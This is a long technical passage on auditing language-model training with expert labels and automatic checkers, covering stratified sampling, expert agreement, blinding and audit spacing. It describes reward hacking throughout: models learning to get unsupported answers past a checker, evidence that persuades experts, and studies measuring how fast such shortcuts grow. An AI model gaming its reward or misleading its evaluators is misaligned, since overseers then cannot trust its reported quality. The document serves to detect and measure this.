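| Ten bins, oracle correction | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Ten bins, one λ fitted for all bins | 0.97 to 1.01 |
| Ten bins, separate λ fitted in each bin | 1.00 to 1.04 |
| Ten bins, scores also set the quotas | 0.51 to 1.72 |

Stratifying provided nearly all of the benefit. Across all four collections, the oracle correction removed only 1.00–5.27% more squared error, equivalent to at most about a dozen of the 250 labels. When the λs were estimated from the available labels, that gain often disappeared. With 50 labels per system, fitting a separate λ in each bin increased the error by 14% to 20%.

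The correction adds little when answers are sampled by score bin. It adjusts for a sample whose scores happen to be higher or lower than those of the whole pool, and taking a fixed number of answers from each bin already prevents most of that difference. In the preference data, the correction was useful without score bins and nearly useless with ten. As a control, Liu, Zou and colleagues shuffled the scores among the outputs before forming the bins. This removed the benefit of stratifying, but the error was no worse than the original mean's.

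This is a good argument for the plain stratified mean, which needs no pilot or fitted λ and is hardly harmed by a worthless checker. The correction is still useful when experts have already checked a simple random sample and it is too late to stratify, or when the audit has too few labels for more than two or three bins.

### Quotas based on the checker's scores

Score-based quotas, shown in the last row of the table, imitate Neyman allocation by treating the scores as true probabilities. They cut the squared error by 49.5% for one system and raised it by 71.7% for another.

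In the system that gained most, five of the ten bins had identical human labels within each bin. Labels could therefore be moved from those bins to the others without making the estimate less precise.

The system that lost most had the quota for its top bin cut from 25 labels to five, which multiplied that bin's contribution to the squared error by more than six. The checker had scored the bin confidently, but only 77% of its answers were supported. The checker may well have ranked answers sensibly on the whole. The quotas went wrong because they relied on the exact size of scores near 1, where a small error in the score causes a large error in the expected variation.

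Exaggerated confidence generally made this worse. When Liu, Zou and colleagues pushed all the scores towards the extremes, so that 0.8 became about 0.94, squared error rose in 26 of 27 tests. Pulling the scores towards the middle reduced the error in 20.

One procedure used about a fifth of the labels as a pilot to adjust the score-based quotas. It calculated quotas from the pilot, averaged them with the score-based quotas, and then pooled all the labels in each bin. Compared with score-based quotas alone, this reduced the squared error for 17 of the 19 systems, by a median of 7%. But its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88.09–93.54% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 93.75–95.08% for score-based quotas fixed in advance with the same pooling.

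Another way of combining the labels was unbiased, but its intervals still contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time when the pilot alone set the quotas. Its estimate of the variance was right on average but usually too low. This can happen when a bin has few labels and few unsupported answers. Most samples then contain no unsupported answer, so the estimated variance for that bin is zero, while an occasional sample gives a very high estimate.

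Methods that use the checker's uncertainty to choose individual outputs for labeling did no better. One had lower error than its own random-sampling version for 18 of the 19 systems, but lower error than the ten-bin stratified mean for only four. It also kept to its budget only on average, and exceeded it in about 48% of runs.

Score-based quotas may also make comparisons between checkpoints less reliable. They reduced the error for most individual systems but identified the best system less often (97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for equal quotas). Systems with different quotas share fewer questions, so less of the error cancels when one system's estimate is subtracted from another's. Two checkpoints with different quotas would lose some of the benefit of shared prompts in the same way.

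### What training does to the checker

All these savings were measured on fixed sets of outputs. Training changes the outputs, and the checker's errors change with them. A checker might be accurate on short answers and poor on the long, heavily cited reports that the model learns to write. If the checker supplies part of the reward, the errors shift towards overscoring, because training favours outputs with high scores, including those that score higher than they should. A different checker built from the same base model or training data would probably share many of its errors. Fisch and colleagues warn that the bias of automatic raters can become much worse when developers tune models to score well on them.

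Here is an invented example in which training teaches the model nothing except how to get unsupported answers past the checker.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-verified support | 60% | 60% |
| Supported outputs that the checker passes | 90% | 90% |
| Unsupported outputs that the checker passes | 20% | 70% |
| All outputs that the checker passes | 62% | 82% |
| Correction needed (points) | 2 | 22 |
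| R² between checker and experts | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Labels needed to match 400 without a checker | 205 | 375 |

If experts check a fresh random sample at each checkpoint, the estimate remains unbiased whatever the checker does. At the late checkpoint, the checker's average is expected to be 82% and the correction 82 − 60 = 22 points, so subtracting the correction gives the true rate of 60%. The estimate does become less precise. An auditor who planned for 205 labels at every checkpoint would expect a 95% margin of error of about ±4.8 points but would get ±6.5 at the late checkpoint. The audit's confidence interval would reflect the wider margin because it is calculated from the checker's errors in the new sample.

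The weight λ also has to be estimated from fresh labels, because its best value falls from 0.71 to 0.33 between these checkpoints. Keeping λ at 0.71 would make the estimate at the later checkpoint slightly less precise than ignoring the checker, and setting it to 1 would make the estimate even less precise. Neither choice would bias the estimate.

Reusing the early correction is a much more serious mistake. An auditor who subtracted 2 points from the late average of 82% would report 80% support when the truth is 60%. In general, the bias equals the change in the checker's average error since the correction was measured. More labels at the early checkpoint would not reduce this bias, and the confidence interval would not reveal it. The reported improvement of 20 points is just the rise in the checker's pass rate, because subtracting the same 2 points from both checkpoints leaves their difference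 unchanged. The expert labels therefore do not affect the trend, which is easy to miss because each figure looks as though experts had corrected it.

In principle, an auditor could reweight the early labels by how much more likely each output has become. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended their method to some such changes in probability. But the probabilities that two checkpoints give the same long answer can differ by a huge factor, so a few labels would carry almost all the weight. An early sample also contains no examples of a trick that the model had not yet learned.

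The AttributedQA results provide some evidence of how a checker performs when a system optimises against it, though the experiment was not designed to test this. Two of the 19 systems used AutoAIS itself to rerank their candidates, which is a mild form of such optimisation. Score-based quotas did the most harm for these two systems, raising squared error by 71.7% and 51.3%, while the largest increase among the other 17 was 9.2%. The top bin with scores near 1 but only 77% support also came from one of these two systems.

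The two systems that had used the checker for reranking also gained least from stratification. With 50 labels per system, ten bins reduced their squared error by 40% and 32%, compared with 43% to 66% for the others. So the checker was less informative about these two systems, but still useful. Reranking may also have improved their answers, since one of them had the highest support of all 19 systems, at 71.4%. Two systems are a small sample, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Reinforcement learning can also optimize against a checker much more strongly than choosing among a few candidates does, so these results don't show how quickly a checker would deteriorate over a full training run.

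The sensible plan is to have experts label a separate random sample of outputs at every checkpoint, with the outputs binned by checker score and each bin sampled in proportion to its size. If many scores become identical, the auditor can break ties at random. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this with every output given the same score and found that the stratified mean was about as accurate as the mean from simple random sampling. An auditor who chooses the sample size assuming an R² near zero will therefore have enough labels even if the checker fails, and will get a more precise estimate if it works. A checker is most likely to remain useful if it was not used in the reward and shares as little as possible with the one that was.

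The correction itself is also worth reporting. In the example, it grows from 2 points to 22 while support stays the same, which shows that the model is getting better at passing the checker without getting better at citing evidence. With 205 random labels at each checkpoint, an audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the correction of about 13 points.

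## What if the experts disagree or are themselves persuaded?

Experts usually agree on whether a particular source supports a claim, but they agree much less when they weigh the claim against everything written on the subject. An auditor can compensate for experts' occasional random mistakes with a larger sample and a correction. But if training makes the model's evidence more convincing to experts as well as to raters, the audit underestimates the growth of the gap, and neither remedy helps.

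### How well experts agree

Two people who each pass nearly every output will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, had two people judge whether the cited passages supported 100 claims, and they agreed on 94. One marked 78 claims supported and the other 82, so they would agree by chance on 0.78 × 0.82 + 0.22 × 0.18 = 68% of claims. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.81.

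Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, even if some skip items. For two raters giving yes-or-no verdicts, it is nearly the same as kappa.

Three other studies collected similar judgments. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two people with master's degrees or equivalent experience checked claims from long AI-written reports against the cited sources. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience verified claims from AI answers about political news. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts received health claims from Reddit, each with the abstracts of ten clinical trials.

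| Study | What the claim was checked against | Possible verdicts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | The cited passages | 4, merged into 2 | κ = 0.81 |
| Han and colleagues | The cited source | 2 | κ = 0.80 |
| Wilde and colleagues | Any evidence the experts found | 2 | α = 0.39 |
| Joseph and colleagues | Ten trial abstracts | 6 | κ = 0.12 |

The task is a more likely reason for the pattern than greater expertise, which doesn't explain why the clinicians agreed least. Two people who check a claim against the same passage start from the same evidence, whereas the specialists in *NewsBench* searched for their own and had to decide how much was enough. From the specialists' recorded reasoning, Wilde and colleagues found that most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard rather than about the facts. For example, one claim said that "most states" openly see a serious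 legitimacy deficit in the structure of the UN Security Council. Experts could read the same government statements and still differ on whether they added up to "most".

The clinicians often disagreed about what a claim meant. One Reddit user wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which could mean easing menstrual symptoms or skipping periods. Agreement stayed low after three rounds of labeling and four hours of meetings to discuss disagreements and refine the instructions. When the clinicians could also draw on their own expertise, kappa was −0.18.

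That study's figures need some caution because the final round covered only five claims. In 20 of the 25 verdicts, the clinicians found no relevant abstracts. All five clinicians gave that verdict on three of the claims, so any two of them agreed at least 60% of the time. Kappa was low partly because so many verdicts fell into one category, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

The high kappa in *DEER* is fragile for the same reason. Of 100 claims, 82 were supported and only 5 were unsupported. Suppose two people each mark 5 of those 87 claims unsupported. If four of their five picks match, kappa is 0.79, and if three match, it is 0.58. An auditor should therefore report the raw counts alongside kappa and include plenty of unsupported outputs in the pilot.

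Experts in a support audit answer the easier kind of question, because the model has already cited its source. But they have to read a whole paper in context, which is harder than reading only an extracted passage, as Cochran's annotators did. A pilot on the audit's own task is a better guide than any of these figures.

High agreement doesn't prove that experts are right. In *NewsBench*, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had accepted but an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these cases, the flag was correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The fact-checker reviewed only claims the AI judge had flagged, so 60% is not the experts' error rate. The experts also had instructions to accept ambiguous claims, whereas an audit should fail any claim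 that its source doesn't fully support.

### What random mistakes do to the figures

Suppose that specialists with unlimited time could settle whether each output truly has support. Sensitivity (Se) is the chance that an expert in the audit passes an output that has it, and specificity (Sp) is the chance that the expert fails an output that lacks it. If a share p of outputs truly has support, experts pass

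Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p.

Any change in p is therefore multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. If Se and Sp are both 0.9, the factor is 0.8. When true support falls from 70% to 60%, the measured figure falls from 66% to 58%, 8 points instead of 10. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the audit needs about 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many outputs to detect the fall.

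The audit can instead overstate the level of the approval-support gap. With 80% approval and 70% true support, the gap is 10 points, but experts with these error rates find support in only 66% of outputs, so the measured gap is 14 points. They wrongly fail 7% of all outputs and wrongly pass only 3%, because there are more good outputs to misjudge. Expert errors distort the false approval share most. If 100 of 1,000 approved outputs lack support, experts catch 90 of them but also fail 90 of the 900 good ones, so the measured share is 18% instead of the true 10%.

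Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their Rogan–Gladen correction solves the equation above for p:

true share = (measured share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

If experts pass 66% of 400 outputs, the corrected share is (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 70%. The correction removes the bias, but dividing by 0.8 widens the 95% margin of error from ±4.6 points to ±5.8.

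The result depends heavily on the two error rates, so guessing them is not good enough. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, the same 66% becomes 64%, and with the two values swapped it becomes 76%. If the auditor estimates the rates from 100 outputs with known answers, 70 supported and 30 not, the margin on the corrected share grows to about ±9 points.

If experts' mistakes are independent, how often they agree gives a rough idea of how accurate they are. Suppose each expert is right with probability a, whether or not the output has support. Two experts then agree on a share A = a² + (1 − a)² of outputs, and their random mistakes multiply the required sample by 1/(2A − 1). If they agree on 94% of outputs, as in Cochran's check, each is right about 97% of the time and the sample must grow by 14%. An alpha of 0.39 corresponds to about 80% agreement if experts reject a fifth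 of the claims. Each expert is then right about 89% of the time, and the sample must grow by two-thirds.

### When later checkpoints persuade the experts too

All of this assumes that experts make mistakes at the same rate at every checkpoint, but training could change that rate. If the model learns to cite evidence that looks conclusive, some of it may convince a specialist who has twenty minutes to check it. In the following invented example, experts become worse at recognising unsupported outputs.

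| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raters approve | 75% | 85% |
| True support | 70% | 60% |
| **True gap (points)** | **5** | **25** |
| Experts' sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Experts' specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Support that experts find | 69.5% | 69% |
| **Measured gap (points)** | **5.5** | **16** |

The true gap grows by 20 points, but the measured gap grows by only 10.5. Of the 9.5-point difference, 8 points come from the fall in specificity and 1.5 from the ordinary shrinkage described above. Expert-verified support appears almost unchanged, so a developer might conclude that raters have become more generous and that the model's citations have not worsened.

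More labels would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong answer. A sample of 100,000 outputs would put the estimated growth very close to 10.5 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't help either if the auditor uses the early error rates, since it then estimates late support at 69% instead of 60%. An old correction for an automatic checker fails for the same reason.

Agreement between experts may not reveal the problem. Two experts misled by the same table will agree about it, so kappa could stay high, or even rise, while specificity falls.

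There is little direct evidence on how often training has this effect on experts. The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since even evaluators with technical training accepted a larger share of the wrong programs after the model was trained with reinforcement learning. They might have accepted fewer if they had had more than ten minutes per program. Time seems to matter for experts too. In *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked specialists from 32 fields to judge AI answers to their own questions, and the specialists called just over half of the claims definitely correct. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to judge a claim with confidence in a short time.

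Experts may also make fewer errors after several audits, as they learn the model's habits and catch tricks they used to miss. The measured gap would then grow faster than the true one.

### Protecting the comparison between checkpoints

Experts shouldn't see an output's checkpoint, its reward score or the raters' verdict. An expert who knows that an output comes from late in training may look harder for faults, and one who knows that raters approved it may judge it more leniently. When Malaviya and colleagues tested the reliability of their labels, they marked whether they agreed with each existing label. For most questions, they agreed with more than 85% of the labels. Someone who labeled the same claims without seeing the earlier labels would probably agree less often.

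Hiding the checkpoint from experts may not be enough if they can infer it from the outputs. Cochran's annotators didn't know that the claims came from two systems, but one system's passages were longer, and a simple length cut-off could identify the system for 97% of the items. Late checkpoints may likewise write longer answers with more citations. The auditor can ask experts to guess which checkpoint each output came from and check whether they do better than chance.

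Experts could also read the cited source before the model's explanation of it, or judge an extracted claim and its source without the rest of the answer. This limits the influence of the model's rhetoric, although a misleading choice of source can still sway them. The auditor must use the same format at every checkpoint and keep enough context to make the claim's meaning clear.

Blinding doesn't prevent experts from becoming stricter or more lenient over several months. If they label early outputs in January and late ones in June, a change in their standards will look like a change in the model. Mixing early and late outputs in one batch, in random order, avoids this because any shift then affects both equally. Each expert should also receive outputs from every checkpoint. Otherwise, one unusually strict expert could make one checkpoint look worse.

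Mixing is harder when developers need results during training, because the late outputs don't exist yet. Developers can instead have experts re-check a fixed set of earlier outputs, called anchor items, in every batch. If experts passed 70% of the anchors in January and pass 62% in June, their standards have probably become stricter. Small drifts are hard to detect this way. If 10% of verdicts change on a second look, 100 anchors give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 9 percentage points, and 400 anchors give the same chance of detecting a shift of about 4.4 points. Experts may also remember an anchor, so a different expert should check it each time where possible.

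Neither mixing nor anchors can show that a late checkpoint has become more persuasive. An expert may apply the same standard to the January anchors as before and still be fooled by a trick the model learned in May.

Adjudication controls careless mistakes and borderline judgments. Two experts judge each output independently, and a third settles any disagreement. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the final verdict is right 97% of the time. The first two disagree on 18% of outputs, so this takes about 2.2 labels per output. But the third expert never sees an output that misled both of the others, so a random sample of unanimous verdicts should also go to adjudication.

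The rule for combining verdicts also matters. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each claim and let a verdict of "supported" override "not enough information". This makes sense if one annotator has found a passage that the others missed. It would be dangerous in an audit, because an unsupported output would pass if any one of three experts were persuaded. If each expert has a specificity of 0.9 and their mistakes are independent, all three correctly fail an unsupported output only 73% of the time.

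Longer checks on a random subsample address persuasion most directly. At each checkpoint, specialists spend perhaps two hours on each selected output, reading the whole source, following its references and looking for evidence against the claim. As with an automatic checker, the auditor then adds the average difference between the verdicts (long minus short) to the short-check estimate of support. The correction is estimated anew at each checkpoint. In the example above, it would be about half a point at the early checkpoint and −9 points at the late one. Detecting that change with 80% power takes about 180 long checks at each checkpoint.

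The auditor needs fewer long checks if they are concentrated on outputs that the experts passed. In the example, 4% of these outputs actually lack support at the early checkpoint and 17% at the late one. With 100 long checks of passed outputs per checkpoint, the auditor has about an 85% chance of detecting the increase. These checks can't correct the overall support rate by themselves, since experts also wrongly fail some outputs, but they can show that experts have become easier to persuade.

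An auditor could also plant unsupported claims in the experts' batches to measure the experts' specificity. Han and colleagues made such claims to test their automatic checker. They negated supported claims or changed their numbers, and had people confirm that the altered claims were unsupported. But a changed number is probably easier to catch than misleading evidence that has survived months of training, so experts may do better on planted errors than on the model's own. The long checks also have this weakness to some degree, because evidence that deceives a specialist for twenty minutes may also do so for two hours.

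### More outputs or more experts per output?

With a fixed number of labels, having one expert check each of many outputs is usually better than having several experts check each of a few. Suppose we have 600 labels, experts are right 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and the true support rate is 70%. The table shows the standard error of the corrected support rate, assuming the experts' accuracy is known.

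| Use of 600 labels | Outputs checked | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per output | 600 | 2.4 |
| Two experts, and a third if they disagree | 275 | 3.0 |
| Three experts per output | 200 | 3.5 |

A second opinion on an old output reduces only the noise from experts' mistakes, while an opinion on a new output also reduces the noise from the choice of outputs, which is larger here.

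Simulations gave a similar result. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to ratings such as whether online comments were toxic, and simulated comparisons between two AI models, one designed to match the human ratings better. They kept the total number of ratings at 2,500 and varied the number per item. When they scored the AI models by agreement with the majority vote, the better one scored higher in 86% of simulations with one rating per item, 70% with five and 56% with 25.

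Measures of the full range of opinion, by contrast, often needed more than ten ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) therefore criticises the common practice of using one to five raters. Using more raters suits questions such as whether a joke is offensive, where the spread of opinion is itself of interest. An audit estimates the share of outputs that have support, which is closer to the majority-vote case. The simulations are only indirect evidence, though, because they used subjective ratings and increased the number of responses from the AI models along with the number of human ratings. Pandita and colleagues also didn't test their recommendations on newly collected data.

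Extra experts per output are more useful when the level of the false approval share matters and nobody knows the experts' error rates well enough to correct for them. In the earlier example, where the true share is 10%, using a single expert per output gives an estimate of 18%, while using the majority verdict of three gives 12%. A sensible compromise is to assign one expert to every output and a second to a random fifth of outputs to measure how often experts agree. For 500 outputs, this requires 100 extra labels.

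### What the labels cost

Niwa and colleagues report the time and cost of labelling in unusual detail. Their three annotators each labelled 1,952 claims, which took 294 hours in total, or about three minutes per label. The work cost $2.50 per label, or $7.50 per claim. At these rates, labelling the 469 outputs needed to detect a 5-point gap would take about 23 hours and cost about $1,200, if each output contained a single claim and received one label.

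Most audits would take longer. The annotators were professionals, but not specialists in the subjects of the claims. They chose from up to ten web pages that software had already found, and stopped reading once they could decide. The team left out PDF files because long documents would take too long to read, but a scientific answer may cite mostly PDFs. Wen and colleagues also gave their evaluators three minutes, to simulate people in a hurry, so experts working at that pace might be no harder to persuade than raters.

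The answers that Niwa and colleagues used contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking every claim once would take about 34 minutes and cost $28 per answer. Checking 469 answers would take 265 hours and cost about $13,000, or somewhat less if several claims share a source. If a specialist charged $150 an hour and spent 20 minutes on each claim (invented figures), each label would cost $50, 20 times as much as in the study.

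Long checks take far more time than a basic audit of single claims. At two hours per output, checking 100 passed outputs at each of two checkpoints takes 400 hours, compared with 23 hours for the basic audit. A developer that doesn't have time for this at every audit could do long checks only at the first checkpoint and the one it intends to release.

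## How often should checkpoints be audited?

With a fixed budget of expert labels, auditing more often means checking fewer outputs each time. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels for a training run of 500 steps. Auditing every 50 steps leaves 100 labels per audit, enough to detect a gap of about 12 points. Auditing every 250 steps leaves 500 labels per audit, enough to detect a gap of about 5 points. But a problem that starts just after one audit can grow for 250 steps before the next.

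The best spacing between audits depends mostly on how fast the approval-support gap grows once it starts, which nobody has measured directly. The closest evidence comes from studies of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing what the developer wanted.

### How fast reward hacking grows

Wang and colleagues built a training environment, CHERRL, and planted a flaw in the reward, so they knew what the model would exploit and could work out when the exploitation began. One judge model scored each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever it found one planted feature: particular words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, or a rigid format. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with each of these four biases on two datasets, HealthBench (medical questions) and VerInstruct (instructions with checkable constraints).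 Six of the eight runs showed reward hacking. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the model may have produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

Wang and colleagues dated the onset with two measures. The reward gap is the average difference between rewards with and without the planted bonus. Shortcut prevalence is the share of the highest-scoring outputs in which software found the planted feature by matching text patterns. Onset is the first step at which both measures, after smoothing, exceed their thresholds. Because any one pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs, with reward gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalences from 15% to 30%, and used the most common onset step.

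| Dataset and planted feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The last column compares the odds of finding the feature in good answers with the odds in poor ones over the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the model had to lose some real quality to earn the bonus, and self-praise took longest to start. An auditor who already suspects a particular citing habit could calculate the same odds ratio from early outputs, although six runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

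The speed of growth after onset matters more for choosing the spacing. In every run but one, the frequency of the shortcut rose by "at least 40%" over the next 100 steps. This probably means percentage points, which fits the one fast run with detailed figures, where the prevalence of the favoured words on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% between steps 93 and 111. The exception was the format run, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. The format may have been hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When asked for it outright, the model produced it 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset of the HealthBench words run from step 133 to step 70, but the format run still took about 140 steps to gain those 10 points.

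CHERRL has limits as a guide to citations. The researchers planted the biases and used one small model for all the runs, and no expert checked whether evidence supported a claim. The "unbiased" score also came from a judge model, but when two of the researchers scored answers from 24 steps themselves, their scores differed from the judge's by only 0.095 on average on a 0-to-1 scale.

Flaws that nobody planted may grow more slowly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with a weaker judge model that made mistakes of its own. Every 25 steps, three stronger models re-judged the answers to a fixed set of 300 test prompts. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and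 from 63% to 75% on science questions. Over 450 steps, the medical rise averages about 6 points per 100 steps, close to CHERRL's slow run. When they trained with a better judge, the share showed no upward trend.

The onset of cheating varies a lot between training runs, so an earlier run of the same kind may be a poor guide to when to audit. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs cheated. Changing the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the number of answers sampled per task could shift the onset substantially, and so could repeating the same recipe. When five real runs were used to estimate the typical onset in five others with the same recipe, the estimate was off by about 24%. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model was off by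 about 11%, but it needed software that could recognise each kind of cheating.

Models that cheated more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. But how often a model already produces each flaw may help predict which one it will exploit first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that this kind of exposure predicts the first flaw exploited better than the judge's accuracy or false positive rate alone. Early outputs can therefore suggest what experts should look for, but the audit schedule has to allow for an onset at almost any step.

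### A rule for spacing audits

No published study gives a formula for the spacing. The one below is a simple model with crude assumptions, intended only for planning.

Suppose the gap starts to grow at some unknown step and then grows by r per step. The developer has N labels for T steps and audits every s steps, so each audit gets n = Ns/T labels. The minimum detectable gap is c/√n. The constant c is about 1.2 for a gap of 10 points with 20% disagreement between raters and experts. It is also about 1.2 for growth measured on shared prompts with a correlation of 0.5, if the baseline has as many labels as the later audit.

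The gap takes c/(r√n) steps to become large enough to detect. The developer then has to wait for the next audit, which takes half a spacing on average. The average delay is therefore

delay = s/2 + (c/r)√(T/(Ns)).

Wider spacing makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The delay is shortest where its derivative with respect to s is zero:

1/2 = (c/2r) √(T/N) s^(−3/2), so

s = ((c/r)√(T/N))^(2/3).

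At this spacing, the second term of the delay equals s, so the average delay is 1.5 spacings. Between audits, the gap should grow by an amount equal to the minimum detectable gap. If it grows by much more, the audits are too far apart, and if it grows by much less, each audit has too few labels.

Here are the results for 500 steps and 1,000 labels, using the two growth rates from CHERRL.

| Growth in the gap | Best spacing (steps) | Labels per audit | Minimum detectable gap (points) | Average delay (steps) | Gap after that delay (points) |
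|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points per 100 steps | 36 | 71 | 14 | 53 | 21 |
| 10 points per 140 steps | 112 | 224 | 8 | 168 | 12 |

The growth of a shortcut is used here as a proxy for the growth of the approval-support gap. The two are equal only if raters approve every additional output with the shortcut, experts reject it, and the two groups would otherwise have agreed about it. If this were true of only half of those outputs, the gap would grow half as fast and the best spacing between audits would be about 59% wider.

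The spacing does not have to be exact. An auditor who doesn't know which growth rate to expect could audit about every 63 steps, for a total of eight audits with 125 labels each. The average delay would be about 58 steps at the fast rate and 181 at the slow one, each within 10% of the best achievable.

The delay falls slowly as labels are added, because it is inversely proportional to the cube root of N. Doubling the label budget cuts the delay by about a fifth, and halving the delay takes eight times as many labels. For the same reason, reserving 250 of the 1,000 labels to investigate what the audits find lengthens the average delay by only about 10%.

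Like the earlier calculation of the best target, this one treats the minimum detectable gap as a sharp cut-off. In reality, an audit with 80% power at 14 points would detect a 7-point gap nearly 30% of the time. Counting these early detections shortens the average delay from 1.5 spacings to about 1.2. It also favours somewhat closer audits, but halving the spacing would then shorten the delay by only about 5% while doubling the number of chances for a false alarm.

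Some problems grow too fast for any affordable audit schedule. The favoured words on HealthBench gained 40 points in 18 steps. For that rate, the formula gives an audit every 11 steps with only 23 labels, too few to detect a gap smaller than 25 points. With audits every 63 steps, such a problem would often be fully developed before an expert saw it. The developer would learn of it about 36 steps late, on average, and would need saved checkpoints to find out when the problem started.

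Whatever spacing the formula gives, the schedule should include the starting checkpoint, as the baseline, and the checkpoint intended for release, which may need the stricter 5-point target.

Easily measured signals can prompt extra audits between the scheduled ones, but the reward score is a poor signal. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues with the cheap judge, the reward score ended every run at or near its highest value. Yet the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

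They found a better signal in the model's own probabilities. They sampled answers with the scoring criteria in the prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the criteria. This difference shrank as the model learned to satisfy the criteria unprompted. When it stopped shrinking, the stronger judges' scores had usually stopped improving too, and the two turning points were within 100 steps of each other in all four runs. That is precise enough to trigger an audit but not to replace one. The signal also requires a reward based on written criteria, and it hasn't been tested on whether evidence supports claims.

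### Spacing by distance from the starting model

An audit schedule measured in steps may not carry over from one training setup to another, because a step can represent very different amounts of training. In one experiment by Moya and colleagues, a model trained for only 20 steps, with 16 responses in each. The automatic verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The gap between the two grew by 58 points. At CHERRL's fast rate of 40 points per 100 steps, it would have grown by 8. However, more than half of the accepted responses in the experiment were already wrong at the start, which gave the training plenty of errors to reinforce.

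An alternative is to audit whenever the model has moved a certain distance from where it started. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = average of log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer at the start),

where the average is over answers that the current model gives. It is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model comes to favour answers that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the light training that improved the model moved it by 0.47 nats, and the heavy training that made it worse moved it by 2.3. Developers can estimate the divergence without any expert labels, since both versions of the model can give a probability for every sampled answer.

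*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard account of how true quality changes with this distance. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked the gold reward.

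They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing among 64 attempts, as GopherCite did, is therefore equivalent to moving about 3.2 nats. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold reward R, measured from its starting value:

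best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off.

The gold reward peaks where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

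d = e^(α/β − 1).

After the peak, more training raises the reward score but lowers the gold reward. If the curve still holds, the gold reward falls back to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance at the peak. For best-of-n, it falls back at only twice the distance at the peak.

An auditor can't use these formulas to predict the peak, because fitting α and β requires the true reward, but they are still useful for deciding where to put the audits. The smaller models' scores rose roughly in proportion to d while the gold reward curved downwards, so the difference grew a little faster than d. If the approval-support gap behaves similarly, it will grow by about the same amount between audits spaced equally in d, and the spacing formula works with d in place of steps.

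If a run is expected to reach a KL divergence of 16 nats, d, the square root of the divergence, goes from 0 to 4. Eight audits equally spaced in d would come at 0.25, 1, 2.25, 4, 6.25, 9, 12.25 and 16 nats. If they were equally spaced in KL divergence instead, the first would come at 2 nats, when d has already covered more than a third of its range.

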